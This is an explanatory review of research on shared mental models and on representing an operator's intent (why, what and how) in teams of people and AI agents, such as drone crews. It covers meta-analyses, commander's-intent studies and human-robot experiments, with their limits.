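# Shared mental models in human-agent teams: representing intent so that people and AI agents can both use it

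## What are shared mental models and intent in a team of people and AI agents?

A human-agent team consists of one or more people and one or more AI agents whose actions depend on each other. An AI agent is software or a robot that perceives, decides and acts on part of the team's task. The crew of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone that the US Air Force flies from the ground, already works in such a team. *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* (Schneider, 2020), a doctoral dissertation at the Air Force Institute of Technology, lists some of the team's members: a pilot, a sensor operator, an autopilot, a route planner, software that keeps the sensors on a target and software that monitors the aircraft's health. Suppose the drone has to reach a distant site and then stay over it for hours. The autopilot can fly there fast or economically. The route planner can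 pick a short route through bad weather or a long one around it, and the sensor software can work from close in or from further out. All three need to act on the pilot's view of whether saving fuel matters more than arriving on time. If the pilot wants to save fuel but only the autopilot has that information, the aircraft will fly economically along a route that may waste fuel.

Experienced human crews settle most questions of this kind without discussing them. Psychologists attribute this ability to a shared mental model, and engineers have tried to apply the idea to machines. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, list information about intent and shared mental models among the requirements for a team of people and autonomous machines. Most of the research, according to Schneider, has gone into helping the person follow what the agent is doing. Fewer researchers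 have studied how the agent can take account of what the person wants, and this is where the drone pilot needs help.

### Mental models, and what it means to share them

A mental model is a simplified internal representation that a person uses to describe, explain and predict something. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the field, gives Donald Norman's example of people who press the clear key on a calculator many more times than they need to. Their mental model is wrong in its details, but they still get the right answer. The review treats a mental model as long-lasting and as something a person can run like a simulation. For example, a pilot who knows how fuel consumption rises with speed can predict how much fuel a faster approach will use. Researchers use a different term, situation awareness, for knowledge of the current state, such as knowing that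 the tank is forty per cent full.

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, extended the idea from individuals to teams to think about team training. They hypothesized that members who understand the task and each other in similar ways can predict what their teammates will need and do. They proposed that each member has up to four models. The first covers the task, including its procedures and possible outcomes, and the second covers the equipment. The third covers the teammates as individuals, including their habits and beliefs. The fourth covers how the team works together, including who has which role, who talks to whom and how often.

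Later researchers often reduce the four to two, a task model and a team model. For example, a drone's sensor operator expects from the task model that the aircraft will turn before it reaches the edge of the permitted airspace, and from the team model that this particular pilot will turn early. Lim and Klein (2006) explain in *Team mental models* that the benefit of sharing these models should be greatest when the work is urgent and team members have little chance to talk. Evidence that both kinds of model help includes an experiment with student pairs in a flight-combat simulation, reported in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000).

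"Shared" is a slightly misleading word, because teammates need a common understanding only of the parts of their work that affect each other. In *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas describe a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a second officer who runs the radar. The pilot probably does not need to know in detail how the radar works, but does need to know when the radar scope lacks some crucial piece of flight information, so as to supply it. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues argue in *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance* that what a team needs to share depends on the circumstances. Sharing more than that may even do harm. According to *Shared mental models and task decomposition* (2022), needless overlap can overload people with information when a team can break its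 task into separate parts.

Sharing therefore means having compatible models, which lead the members to expect the same things where they have to coordinate. Sometimes agreement is enough. In an example from *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, two people passing in a corridor only need to both expect to pass on the right. But compatible models can also be wrong about facts, and two pilots who agree on the wrong flight characteristics for their aircraft are still in trouble.

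When a teammate is software, the person needs a mental model of the agent, and the agent needs a computational representation of the person. Schneider recounts an incident in which the pilot's model of the agent was wrong. The aircraft was climbing when air traffic control cleared it to a lower altitude, and the pilot commanded the autopilot to descend. In that situation, the autopilot's programming put it into a mode that held the vertical speed, so the aircraft kept climbing until it violated its clearance, though nothing worse happened. The pilot knew where the aircraft was and where it should go, and lacked only an accurate model of how the autopilot would respond to the command.

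### Intent: why, what and how

Intent is what someone is committed to achieving. Schneider takes the concept from the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom intentions are fairly stable attitudes that people use in further reasoning about what to do. Intentions help a person identify useful actions and choose among them, and they supply partial plans that the person fills in later. They are valuable to teammates because they are stable. Someone who intends to land at dusk will probably still intend to in ten minutes, so others can plan around that.

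Lyons and colleagues also use "intent" to mean a teammate's goodwill, or whether the teammate is working for the team's goals or its own, because this affects how far others trust it. The drone pilot's problem is narrower because Schneider assumes the operator is trained and committed to the mission, and asks what the operator is trying to do and how.

Schneider divides intent into why, what and how, using a surveillance flight as an example. The why is the mission, in this case watching a target. It seldom changes, and when it does, it is usually because somebody outside the team, such as a commander, changes it. The what is the series of tasks that achieves the mission: find the target, confirm its identity, set up a pattern to fly, keep the target in view and report on it. The team moves through these fairly quickly. The how is the priorities and limits that govern how the team carries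 out the tasks. Schneider writes that when operators are asked about these, they invariably answer that it depends.

In this example, how the operator flies the drone depends on the adversary. Against one who can detect the drone, the operator might fly fast, because speed helps it manoeuvre and survive, and choose a height and distance from which a single pass gives enough detail. Against a less capable adversary, the operator might fly slowly to save fuel and watch for longer, staying just high and distant enough that people on the ground are unlikely to see or hear the drone. Both flights have the same list of tasks, so an autopilot given only that list could not distinguish between them.

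Other writers use the three words differently. In the hierarchies that Jens Rasmussen developed for analysing complex systems, an item's why is whatever sits one level above it, and its how is whatever sits one level below. Setting up a flight pattern would then be part of how one watches a target. Schneider's how, by contrast, is a set of criteria for choosing between several ways of doing the same task. Sterling and Taveter, who write about modelling agents, call such a criterion a quality goal. Their example is a robot that stacks pallets and has to balance the number it completes per hour against safety and security.

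Designers have mostly focused on the what. Schneider surveyed systems that perform intent estimation, in which an agent infers a person's intent from the situation and the person's behaviour. Of the 21 entries in Schneider's table, 19 estimate what the person is trying to do. Seven address the how, six of them together with the what. Schneider nevertheless thinks the how is a good thing for an agent to infer, because it changes with the situation, and a drone's software often has at least as much data about the situation as the operator does. The what is better stated outright. Schneider considered the why generally irrelevant to the agents of 2020, which were narrow programs with one job each. This judgement is more specific to its time than the others, because it depends on what an agent can do with a stated purpose.

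### Coordinating with and without messages

Any part of intent can reach a teammate in more than one way. Schneider's definitions depend on whether somebody sends a message on purpose and whether the main purpose of that message is to synchronise the team's actions.

Explicit communication is any deliberate message, as when the pilot mentions to the sensor operator that the aircraft is nearing its area of operations. If the main purpose of the message is to synchronise, it is also explicit coordination. For example, the pilot might ask the sensor operator to verify that they are approaching the river shown on the map. Implicit communication is behaviour that informs others without a message, such as the pilot leaning forward and starting to fly the aircraft by hand. Implicit coordination means synchronising based on such behaviour, or on a message sent for another reason, as when the sensor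 operator sees the pilot lean forward and readies the camera.

The name for this last kind comes from a 1989 experiment by Kleinman and Serfaty, in which pairs of people allocated resources at different tempos. *Investigating The Mechanisms That Drive Implicit Coordination In Teams* (Hoeft, 2006) recounts that at the highest tempo, participants communicated less while their performance held steady. Partners in the better teams made almost all their resource transfers without being asked. Kleinman and Serfaty attributed this to shared mental models. Hoeft reviewed later studies and found that researchers kept offering shared models as the explanation without having shown that they were the cause.

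Coordination of either kind is easier with common ground, the knowledge that each party holds and can assume the other holds too. If the area has two walled compounds and the pilot says "back to the compound", the other crew member understands only because both know which one they have been watching. People build common ground in conversation. *Understanding Is a Process* (Blaha, Abrams and colleagues, 2022) calls this a hard challenge for machines, especially robots.

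Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and time. It rises, for instance, when a new airspace restriction forces a pilot who is watching a building to plan another route while still watching. Coordination also adds to workload. In fully explicit coordination, as Schneider describes it, the sender works out what every teammate should do, then words and sends the instructions, which the receivers only have to understand and carry out. Implicit coordination moves part of this work to the receivers, who must read the situation and choose their own actions.

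The difference could be large for one person in charge of several narrow agents. A pilot who coordinates explicitly with four of them must compose four sets of instructions and follow four situations. Schneider's comparison of the effort involved is an estimate based on earlier literature rather than new measurements, though its direction is hard to dispute. The saving in effort shrinks or vanishes if the agents misread the situation, because the pilot must then notice the error, find out which agent made it and correct it.

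### What a representation of intent has to do

Schneider concludes from this that a representation of intent must be explicit, so that agents can share it and operators can understand it. This requires a record separate from the internal workings of any one agent. Earlier assistants for pilots had no such record. Their designers built intent into a graph of goals and plans that was largely opaque to the operator and to other software, and the operator had no easy way to correct the system's estimate of intent when it was wrong.

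The representation must also be easy to communicate. Schneider's reason is that an agent will sometimes estimate intent wrongly, and correcting it should not add workload for an operator who is already under stress. A sudden change in the situation is likely to make the estimate wrong and occupy the operator at the same time, so a correction that takes a minute of working through menus would be hard to fit in. Finally, the representation must carry enough information to give team members context for understanding each other. The instruction "Go to the site" meets the first two requirements but doesn't provide this context.

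These requirements rest on argument, because Schneider had no complete system for testing whether a team performs better with such a representation. Schneider offered a ranked list of priorities, alongside a list of limits, as one candidate. The underlying claim is that people and AI agents will coordinate better if the operator's intent is in a form that both can read and that the operator can state quickly and correct easily, even when overloaded. Each part of this claim is open to challenge. A readable record might be unnecessary if agents inferred intent accurately enough, and an operator with time to spare could give detailed instructions instead.

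The demands for easy communication and for rich information also conflict. "Save fuel" takes a second to say, but it leaves open whether fuel matters more than a sharp picture, and whether it still matters once the adversary has spotted the drone. An operator who ranks three criteria chooses from 6 possible orders. Ranking six criteria means choosing from 720, with more comparisons to think through before entering anything. A busy person has to state and check any detail that helps an agent choose well, and has to find and change it when it is wrong.

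Shared mental models partly solve this problem, because a message can be short when the receiver already knows most of its content. Schneider notes that experienced teams develop their own vocabulary, in which a brief term stands for a state of affairs and the plan that goes with it. If a team works out in training, when there is time, what "save fuel" implies for speed, route and sensors, those two words are enough in flight. This works only for situations that somebody foresaw. In any other, the pilot has to explain at length, possibly with very little time to do it.

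## Do people in teams work better when their mental models agree?

In teams made up only of people, they usually do, but the effect is moderate and varies a lot between kinds of team.

To study this, researchers need to measure how closely two people's mental models agree. The flight-combat experiment in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* used 56 pairs of students. Each student separately rated how pairs of concepts from the task were related. The rating scale, as quoted in *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (Van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues, 2022), ran from −4 (more of one requires less of the other) to 4 (more of one requires more of the other). If one partner rated speed and tight turning at −3 and the other rated them at 3, the two would expect different things of each other in a dogfight. An algorithm treated each student's ratings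 as a network of linked concepts and measured how closely the partners' networks matched.

Pairs with more similar models of either kind later worked together better and performed better. Team process, meaning what members do together, such as planning and coordinating, fully accounted for the link between similarity and performance. This fits the theory that similar models help by improving coordination. But the researchers measured similarity rather than creating it, so a talent for flight games might explain both why some students rated the concepts alike and why they flew well.

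### How large is the effect?

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 65 studies of team cognition, covering 3,738 teams. Team cognition includes shared mental models and transactive memory, which is a team's knowledge of which member knows what. After correction for measurement error, team cognition had a correlation of .38 with performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) repeated the analysis with 128 studies, under the same title, and found a correlation of .35. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a correlation of .35 means that about 61 of every 100 teams with above-average team cognition also perform above average, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

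For shared mental models alone, the correlation with performance rose from .32 in the first analysis to .39 in the second, while the correlation for transactive memory fell from .44 to .29. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams have become more specialised and spread out, and so depend more on a common understanding of the work. That may be right, but the order of the two correlations reversed when the pool of studies doubled, and it could easily reverse again. It is safer to conclude that the correlation between shared models and performance is somewhere between .3 and .4.

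*Conditioning team cognition* (Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2021), the newest of these analyses, also reports an average correlation of .35. This only weakly confirms the 2017 figure, because the research groups overlap and the 107 studies appear to be largely the same. The paper's main contribution is its comparison of different kinds of team. The correlation was .42 in teams whose members differed in social categories such as gender or culture, and .41 in teams that depended heavily on outsiders. In other kinds of team it was as low as .22. Niler and colleagues conclude that team cognition matters most where little else supports the team. Clear authority, such as that of a drone crew's pilot in command, can partly replace team cognition because everyone knows who settles a disagreement.

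DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that similar and accurate mental models correlated less with performance in action teams (.25) than in decision-making teams (.40) or project teams (.52). They had expected these models to matter most in action teams, such as combat crews, which do time-critical physical work together. The result makes this research harder to apply to drone crews. Measurement may explain part of the gap. Across all types of team, the models had a correlation of .42 with subjective ratings of performance but only .26 with objective measures such as simulation scores. Raters may give a team credit for visibly agreeing, which simulation scores don't count. If researchers use simulation scores more often for action teams, the correlations for those teams will be lower.

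### Similar models and correct models

Researchers measure the similarity of teammates' mental models by comparing them with each other, and their accuracy by comparing each one with an expert's. A team's models can be similar but inaccurate, as when two pilots agree on the wrong flight characteristics for their aircraft. Because they agree, neither will object. If only one were wrong, they might argue about it and find the mistake before it mattered.

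In the 2010 analysis, team performance had a correlation of .30 with the similarity of members' mental models and .34 with their accuracy. The margins of error overlap, so this doesn't establish that accuracy matters more. But the results for similarity varied more between settings. The range that should contain 80 per cent of the true correlations ran from .05 to .54 for similarity and from .21 to .47 for accuracy. In some settings, agreement was almost unrelated to performance, possibly because it helps only when the shared model is roughly right, though the analysis did not test this.

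Measuring the accuracy of a team's mental model against an expert's also has a problem. The expert's model covers a fixed set of concepts, and *Estimating the Accuracy of Team Mental Models Through Transition-Phase Information-Sharing*, a dissertation, points out that teams may discuss things outside it. A team gets no credit for noticing something important that the expert left out.

Similarity scores also treat disagreements of the same size as equally serious. *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2021) compares two misunderstandings about who is responsible for a critical task. Both people do the task if each thinks it is their own job, but neither does it if each thinks it is the other's.

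Many researchers ask team members whether they agree, which is much easier than comparing their mental models. Van Rensburg and colleagues warn that members can misjudge this, so their answers can falsely indicate agreement. They cite earlier work in which perceived agreement was associated with a team's viability, while actual agreement was associated with its performance.

### How shared models replace messages

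Entin and Serfaty (1999) hypothesized in *Adaptive Team Coordination* that effective teams under stress rely on shared models to switch from explicit to implicit coordination. They developed training to help teams make this switch. Some leaders also learned to give short periodic updates, and those leaders' teams anticipated more.

Anticipating here means sending information before somebody asks for it. Butchibabu, Sparano-Huiban and colleagues (2016) cite this experiment as one of several in which teams performed better when they mainly shared information this way. They call this implicit coordination, although the members still send messages. For example, a sensor operator who knows that the pilot needs a wind reading before each turn can send it just beforehand. That takes one message instead of two, and the pilot doesn't have to remember to ask.

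To do this, the sensor operator has to know that a turn is coming, and the leader's updates help with that. Everyone can learn what is likely to happen next from one short announcement, which can save several questions. The updates continue during the work because the situation keeps changing. The shared model from the morning's briefing won't include the pilot's later decision to turn early.

Talking beforehand also helps. Stout, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Milanovich reported in 1999 that teams that planned well had more similar mental models, communicated more efficiently when workload was high, and coordinated better. In both experiments, teams needed fewer words later because someone had already told the others explicitly what the team was trying to do, at a time when they could listen.

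*Coordinating Mechanisms Are More Important Than Team Processes* studied emergency dispatchers and paramedics, who work in different places. Shared mental models predicted how aware people were of the situation, but closed-loop communication, in which the receiver confirms each message, did not. This suggests that shared understanding matters more than careful messaging, though the result is an association in one kind of team and doesn't justify abandoning message confirmation.

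### Commander's intent

Armed forces have long tried to state intent before fighting starts. IDA, a US defence research institute, gives the example of Admiral Nelson, who told his captains at Trafalgar that if they could not see or understand the flagship's signals, none of them could do very wrong by bringing their ship alongside an enemy's.

The US Army now requires a written statement of commander's intent in its orders. According to Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, the statement should give the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the conditions that count as success, and be short enough for subordinates two levels down to remember. If the plan fails, they can improvise in a way the commander would approve of. This makes the statement the closest equivalent in human teams to the explicit representation that Schneider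 wants for AI agents.

*Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) tested how well communicating intent works in four US Army battalions. Each battalion commander spent a week with staff writing an order that included a statement of intent. Each one's four company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. The researchers read all the orders and invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their assigned mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, they succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next.

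The battalion commanders first said what they expected their subordinates to do. The company commanders then thought aloud on video about how to respond. After watching the recordings, the battalion commanders said that the response matched their intent in only 17 of the 32 cases (53 per cent). In three of those 17, the company commander had misread the information and arrived at the right action by luck. In three more, the action differed substantially from what the battalion commander had wanted, but he accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding all six leaves 11 of 32 (34 per cent). That may be too strict, because a commander who accepts a different action has arguably been understood. Counting the three accepted actions as matches gives 14 of 32 (44 per cent).

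These figures are all poor for officers who had two weeks to prepare and a formal procedure for communicating intent. But the experiment had no comparison group without a written statement, so we can't tell whether the statements helped. The rate might have been even lower without them. The sample was also small, with 16 company commanders facing two surprises each.

Company commanders who failed generally did not refer to the statement of intent. One ordered a move that the unit had no time to complete. A few waited for more information before acting, and some stuck to their assigned mission while a major event next to them endangered the wider operation. Better wording of the intent statements would not have prevented most of these failures. Shattuck notes in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* that Army schools taught officers to write intent statements but gave them almost no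 practice in interpreting them.

Some commanders also disagreed about the meaning of standard terms such as "delay", so two commanders could read the same statement and understand it differently. The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months. Shattuck saw no sign that those who had served longer did better, though with so few people a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

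Holder reports that Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words and often ignored the Army's guidance on content and structure. In Holder's view, an intent statement is not enough without background knowledge to interpret it.

The content of the statement also matters. Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, compared two kinds of statement in a simulated law-enforcement task. One kind prescribed the commander's preference for specific actions, while the other gave the values for choosing between actions, which Holder describes as priorities about things like risk and cost. To measure understanding, they had people rank the possible courses of action and calculated the rank correlation between the commander's order and the subordinates'. The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they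 are reversed. For example, if a commander ranks four actions A, B, C, D and a subordinate ranks them B, A, C, D, the most common version of the formula, Spearman's, gives 0.8. This measure gives credit for nearly correct rankings, unlike a yes-or-no verdict, and doesn't depend on how lenient the commander is.

When the mission changed unexpectedly, subordinates agreed with the commander more if the statement had included values. Once a suspect has driven away, for example, an instruction to surround the house is useless, but subordinates can still put protecting bystanders before making an arrest. This is the best evidence from human teams for Schneider's emphasis on how the operator wants things done, because quality goals such as saving fuel are values in this sense. However, the finding only concerns agreement, and subordinates can agree with a commander whose priorities are bad.

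### Does team cognition lie in knowledge or in interaction?

In *Interactive Team Cognition* (2013), Cooke, Gorman, Myers and Duran object to the whole approach of comparing members' mental models. They argue that team cognition is something a team does through its members' interaction, so researchers should observe the whole team while it works. In their view, a team needs the right information to reach the right person in time. Comparing what each member knows would miss most of this, especially when members have specialised jobs and no reason to know the same things.

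In *Team coordination dynamics*, three-person teams flew simulated uncrewed aircraft in two sessions. For the second session, some people stayed with their team and others joined a different one. The researchers then introduced unexpected changes, called "roadblocks". Coordination was more stable in the mixed teams, and teams with more stable coordination overcame more roadblocks. If working together builds shared models and shared models help teams adapt, the intact teams should have done better.

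This is a problem for the simple version of the theory, but knowledge could still explain it. People who had worked in two teams had seen two ways of doing the job and may have learned more about what a teammate might do. Other evidence suggests that familiarity helps teams. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues cite a 1989 study of flight crews in which having flown together contributed to the crew's shared understanding and communication.

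The main reply to the objection is that shared knowledge helps predict performance even after interaction is taken into account, which it shouldn't if it were only a by-product of good interaction. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that team process and cohesion together explained 11.6 per cent of the variation in performance, and that adding team cognition raised this to 18.4 per cent. In the 2017 update, adding team cognition raised the figure from 12 to 17 per cent. Supporters of the interactive view can answer that the process measures in these studies were too crude. Ratings of how well a team coordinated don't capture the moment-to-moment patterns that Cooke and colleagues care about, so some of the effect attributed to knowledge may be due to interaction.

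The two positions are closer than they first appear. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus quote an earlier review: "Process begets structure, which in turn guides process". Team members build common knowledge by working and talking together, then use it when they next have to coordinate. The flight-combat experiment fits this account, since similar models helped only through what the partners did together. The company commanders who acted as their superiors wanted fit it too, since they referred to the written intent and also recognised that they had to coordinate with the neighbouring units before they moved.

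## Does the benefit hold when a teammate is an AI agent?

The benefit probably holds, but researchers have tested it less directly than in human teams. In experiments, teams did better when their AI agents pooled information and when people understood how their agents worked. Few studies have measured both a person's mental model and an agent's to see whether the team does better when the two match, which would be the closest equivalent of the research on human teams.

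### What can match when one side is software

A pilot and an autopilot may have compatible models of the task, such as how much fuel a detour will use, without having good models of each other. The pilot can also understand the autopilot perfectly while the autopilot represents nothing about the pilot. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* describes this as the normal case. Almost any program has something like a task model, because some part of it represents the outside world, but a program built for one task generally has no team model unless its designers add one.

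Two people can each adjust until their expectations match, but designers fix much of an agent's behaviour in advance, including its vocabulary, the commands it accepts and often the order in which it and the person take turns. Where the behaviour is fixed, only one set of expectations is correct, and the person has to learn it. The review concludes that similarity then depends on how accurately the person's expectations match the agent's actual behaviour. For example, when the autopilot held its vertical speed and kept climbing, the pilot's expectation was wrong. An explicit representation of intent would shift some of the work of matching expectations from the person to the agent.

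Some agents model people, but usually people in general. According to the review, many of these models treat a person as an analytical computer limited only by the information it has received. Models learned from data tend to be trained on data recorded beforehand from many people. An agent using such a model would treat a pilot who always turns early as an average pilot who keeps behaving unexpectedly.

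The 2022 review found three open questions: how to build the agent's side of a shared model, how to measure whether it matches the human's side, and what leads the two to match. No study had yet quantitatively linked any version of the idea to better team performance, or taken measurements from both the human and the AI members of a team.

### How an agent could store and use a shared model

A framework from 2017, which Gervits, Thurston and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, later put to the test, specifies what an agent would have to store. Its running example is a mass-casualty emergency in which paramedics in protective suits work beside robots that carry supplies and assess victims. Each robot draws on five kinds of record:

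- **Capabilities and tendencies:** what each teammate can do and perceive, and what it tends to do in a given situation.
- **Current states:** what each teammate knows, believes and is trying to achieve, which plans it has adopted, and how tired or overloaded it is.
- **Norms and obligations:** who outranks whom, who has proposed or accepted a goal, and what each teammate must or may do.
- **Activities and equipment:** what has to be true before an action, what will be true afterwards, and which tools it needs.
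- **Roles:** the goals, abilities, equipment and duties that go with a job such as searcher.

These records cover the "what" of intent well but have no separate category for the "how", although an obligation can express a limit such as "stay out of the danger zone".

Simple rules keep the records up to date. If a robot sees a paramedic, it records the paramedic's location. If the paramedic proposes a goal and the robot accepts, it records that both of them now believe the robot has that goal. If a teammate says something within the robot's hearing, the robot records it as true, because the framework assumes that team members are truthful. Sensors provide information that teammates don't state, such as their workload. The agent treats a faster speaking rate, more unfinished sentences and a less variable heart rate as signs of rising workload, and converts them into a score from 0 to 100.

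The robots hold all this in one distributed store. If Room 7 collapses, people have to tell each other and remember who has heard, while the robots need to record only once that it collapsed and which people don't yet know. This saves a lot of messages between robots, but somebody still has to tell the paramedics. Sharing one store also means that if a paramedic wrongly reports that Room 7 is clear, every robot has the error at once.

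An agent predicts how a change in assignments would affect each person, then adjusts its own work or proposes a swap. Suppose a paramedic is treating a victim and also has to send status reports to the team leader. The sensors indicate that the paramedic has passed 85 on the workload scale, which the framework classes as extreme overload. The system recalculates who is best placed to do each job, and a robot takes over the reports.

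The framework's designers also compare two versions of a scene in which a robot finds a victim it cannot treat. Without the shared store, the robot contacts other robots one by one to find supplies, the second robot asks its own paramedic for permission, and the paramedic who came to help waits. With the store, the first robot already has a record of who holds spare supplies, and the supplies are on their way when it calls for help. The scene is a thought experiment. In 2017 nobody had built the whole system, and robots had run only parts of it.

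### Robots with and without a common store

Gervits and colleagues built a version of the framework into two simulated robots and had people work with them in virtual reality, aboard a spacecraft orbiting Mars. Each participant's main job was to mark rocks and radiation zones on a map as a rover on the planet called out coordinates once a minute. Tubes in the ship's three wings also kept getting damaged, and the participant had to find a damaged tube and switch it off before a robot could repair it. Participants directed the robots by voice, and the robots worked on their own when they had no instructions.

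In one condition, both robots used the same knowledge base, while in the other, each had its own and the robots couldn't communicate with each other. The robots followed the same decision rules in both conditions, including a rule that sent an idle robot to the next wing without a robot. With separate knowledge bases, each robot's record of the other's location was usually out of date, so both often ended up in the same wing. Moving to another wing then took about 30 seconds. Participants could have prevented the overlap by telling each robot what the other was doing, but they generally didn't.

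The researchers recruited 36 people and analysed data from 26, with 13 in each condition. They scored each team by multiplying the length of its session in minutes by the accuracy of the map. Longer sessions counted as more successful because a session lasted longer if the team kept up with repairs.

| Average result | Separate knowledge bases | Common knowledge base | Statistically significant? |
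|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5.60 | 9.51 | Yes |
| Length of session | 516 s | 689 s | Yes |
| Map accuracy | 63% | 81% | Yes |
| Damaged tubes repaired | 35% | 54% | Yes |
| Time to repair a tube | 160 s | 138 s | No |
| Workload rating | 4.24 | 4.12 | No |
| Situation awareness rating | 5.73 | 5.59 | No |

The score was 70 per cent higher with a common knowledge base. The size of the gain is uncertain because the sample was small. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the averages and their spread, is about 1.4 to 6.4 points. The researchers also excluded ten people. Eight of them had sessions close to the shortest possible length, scored zero on the map, or both, which the researchers treated as failure to follow instructions. But session length and map accuracy were also the outcomes, so excluding people on those grounds could have made the difference look larger or smaller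 than it was.

Participants' workload ratings barely changed. Gervits and colleagues had predicted this because they expected people to spend any effort they saved on the main task, and the better maps fit that explanation. A test this small could also miss a moderate reduction in workload. Still, an aid that spares an operator some coordination may improve their work without making them less busy.

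*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* objects that the experiment did not test a shared model between people and robots. The knowledge base contained nothing about the participant's knowledge or goals, and the researchers never measured the participants' mental models. The objection is correct, and the experiment shows only that two robots coordinate better when they have the same information. That still supports giving a drone's programs one record of the pilot's priorities, because a busy pilot may well not repeat them to each program, just as the participants rarely passed information between the robots.

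### People and agents deciding together

Experiments at the Georgia Institute of Technology come closer to studying the relationship between person and agent. *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (Walsh and Feigh, 2023) describes a series in which people used city maps to make decisions, weighing information such as population and power supply.

Walsh and Feigh first tried to tell from behaviour alone whether someone was deciding analytically or using shortcuts. Their classifier chose the right category about 92 per cent of the time on a map of Chicago and 81 per cent on a map of Houston. So an agent can learn something about how a person decides without asking, although its accuracy may drop when the task changes. In a later experiment, people judged an AI agent's performance fairly well, but tended to sort it into crude categories instead of using a continuous scale. Walsh and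 Feigh warn that someone who classes an agent as "good" may then rely on it too much.

The last experiment varied the participants' mental models and the agent's separately. Some participants received accurate information about both the task and the agent, some about the agent only, and some about neither. A quiz checked their understanding. The agent pursued either the team's score or only its own, and Walsh and Feigh count the version that pursued the team's score as having a model of the user.

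Participants with an inaccurate model of the task scored about 13 per cent lower than fully informed ones, and those with inaccurate models of both the task and the agent scored about 22 per cent lower. Giving the agent a model of the user raised scores by 5 per cent, which was not statistically significant. But it saved participants about 8 seconds and 5 clicks per task, and they reported less effort and mental demand.

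People who understood an agent that ignored their goals could make up for it by working longer and harder. People who did not understand the agent put in less effort and scored worse, even if the agent was pursuing the team's goals. In this task, the person's model mattered more for the quality of decisions, and the agent's model mattered more for workload. Schneider's argument is mostly about workload, so the finding about the agent's model supports it.

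The support is limited because Walsh and Feigh called these findings preliminary and gave no sample size. The agent's "model of the user" was also a choice of goal, and an agent that pursues the team's score will make more useful suggestions even if it represents nothing about how its user thinks. In the dissertation that came out of this research, *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, Walsh (2023) concludes that shared models made decisions faster and more accurate, but that models on only one side had both good and bad effects.

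In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025), each participant worked with two agents. The participant managed disaster relief in a storm-struck city and had to place food and a generator where they would help most. Each agent suggested where to put one of the two and supplied a map that combined flooding with no-go areas. The two agents' maps were identical in some teams and conflicted in others. The agents were right half the time in every condition.

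Some participants also received an explanation of how the agents could be inconsistent with each other and how this would affect the maps. Their decisions improved over time, and they were no slower and reported no greater task load. They accepted more of the agents' suggestions without becoming biased towards them, and when the agents conflicted, they were better at judging which one was more competent. Participants without the explanation were more vigilant, which is sensible for someone who doesn't know what might go wrong. The "mental model" in this experiment was a briefing on a fault the researchers built in. Operators of real systems often discover a fault only when it happens, so the benefit would probably be smaller for them.

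*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports two online studies with 90 people each. Participants first decided whether to land a probe on Mars, then saw an AI agent's scripted verdict and made a final decision. Before the first decision, some saw information on the weather, satellite positions and entry angle, while others saw only charts of the proposed trajectory.

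In the first study, the agent was always right. Before seeing its verdict, participants who knew the conditions matched it 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 60 to 85 per cent for the others. After seeing it, every group agreed with it about 90 per cent of the time, with no significant difference between groups.

In the second study, the agent was right only 60 per cent of the time, and knowing the conditions had no significant effect on initial agreement. When the agent was wrong, informed participants followed its advice less often, but they still ended up agreeing with it in roughly 40 per cent of those cases. Knowing the conditions also increased their effort and mental demand, and did not significantly change their trust in the agent.

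Srivastava and colleagues used agreement as a rough measure of shared awareness. Good teams agreed more in the first study, but in the second they agreed less whenever the agent was wrong. The rate of agreement between person and agent is therefore not enough to distinguish a well-coordinated team from an operator who trusts the agent too readily.

### Ways of measuring a match, and what they miss

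Shared mental models are difficult to measure, and many researchers don't try. They give a team a shared display or joint training, assume that this produces a shared model, and record the team's performance. Researchers who do measure shared models have several methods, but nearly all were designed for people.

In *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, Kolb and Feigh (2024) had people cook soup with a robot in a video game. The game paused every 30 seconds so that players could answer two multiple-choice questions, such as how many more soups the team could make. The researchers later replayed the games of 30 participants and computed which answers the robot would have predicted for each person, based on what that person could have seen.

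The predictions matched the answers between 50 and 75 per cent of the time. Narrowing the robot's field of view made no significant difference. Many of the mismatches probably arose because the predictions assumed that people notice and remember everything in front of them. GPT-4, an early large language model, did about as well as handwritten rules when given the same record of what the person had seen. The robot never acted on these predictions, so the study can't show whether this accuracy is enough to help a team.

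This method mostly measures situation awareness and reveals less about the lasting mental model behind it. The questions can also change what people pay attention to. An agent with a readable database can answer by printing a value, but a neural network may have no such value, and any answer it generates may have little to do with how it chooses its actions.

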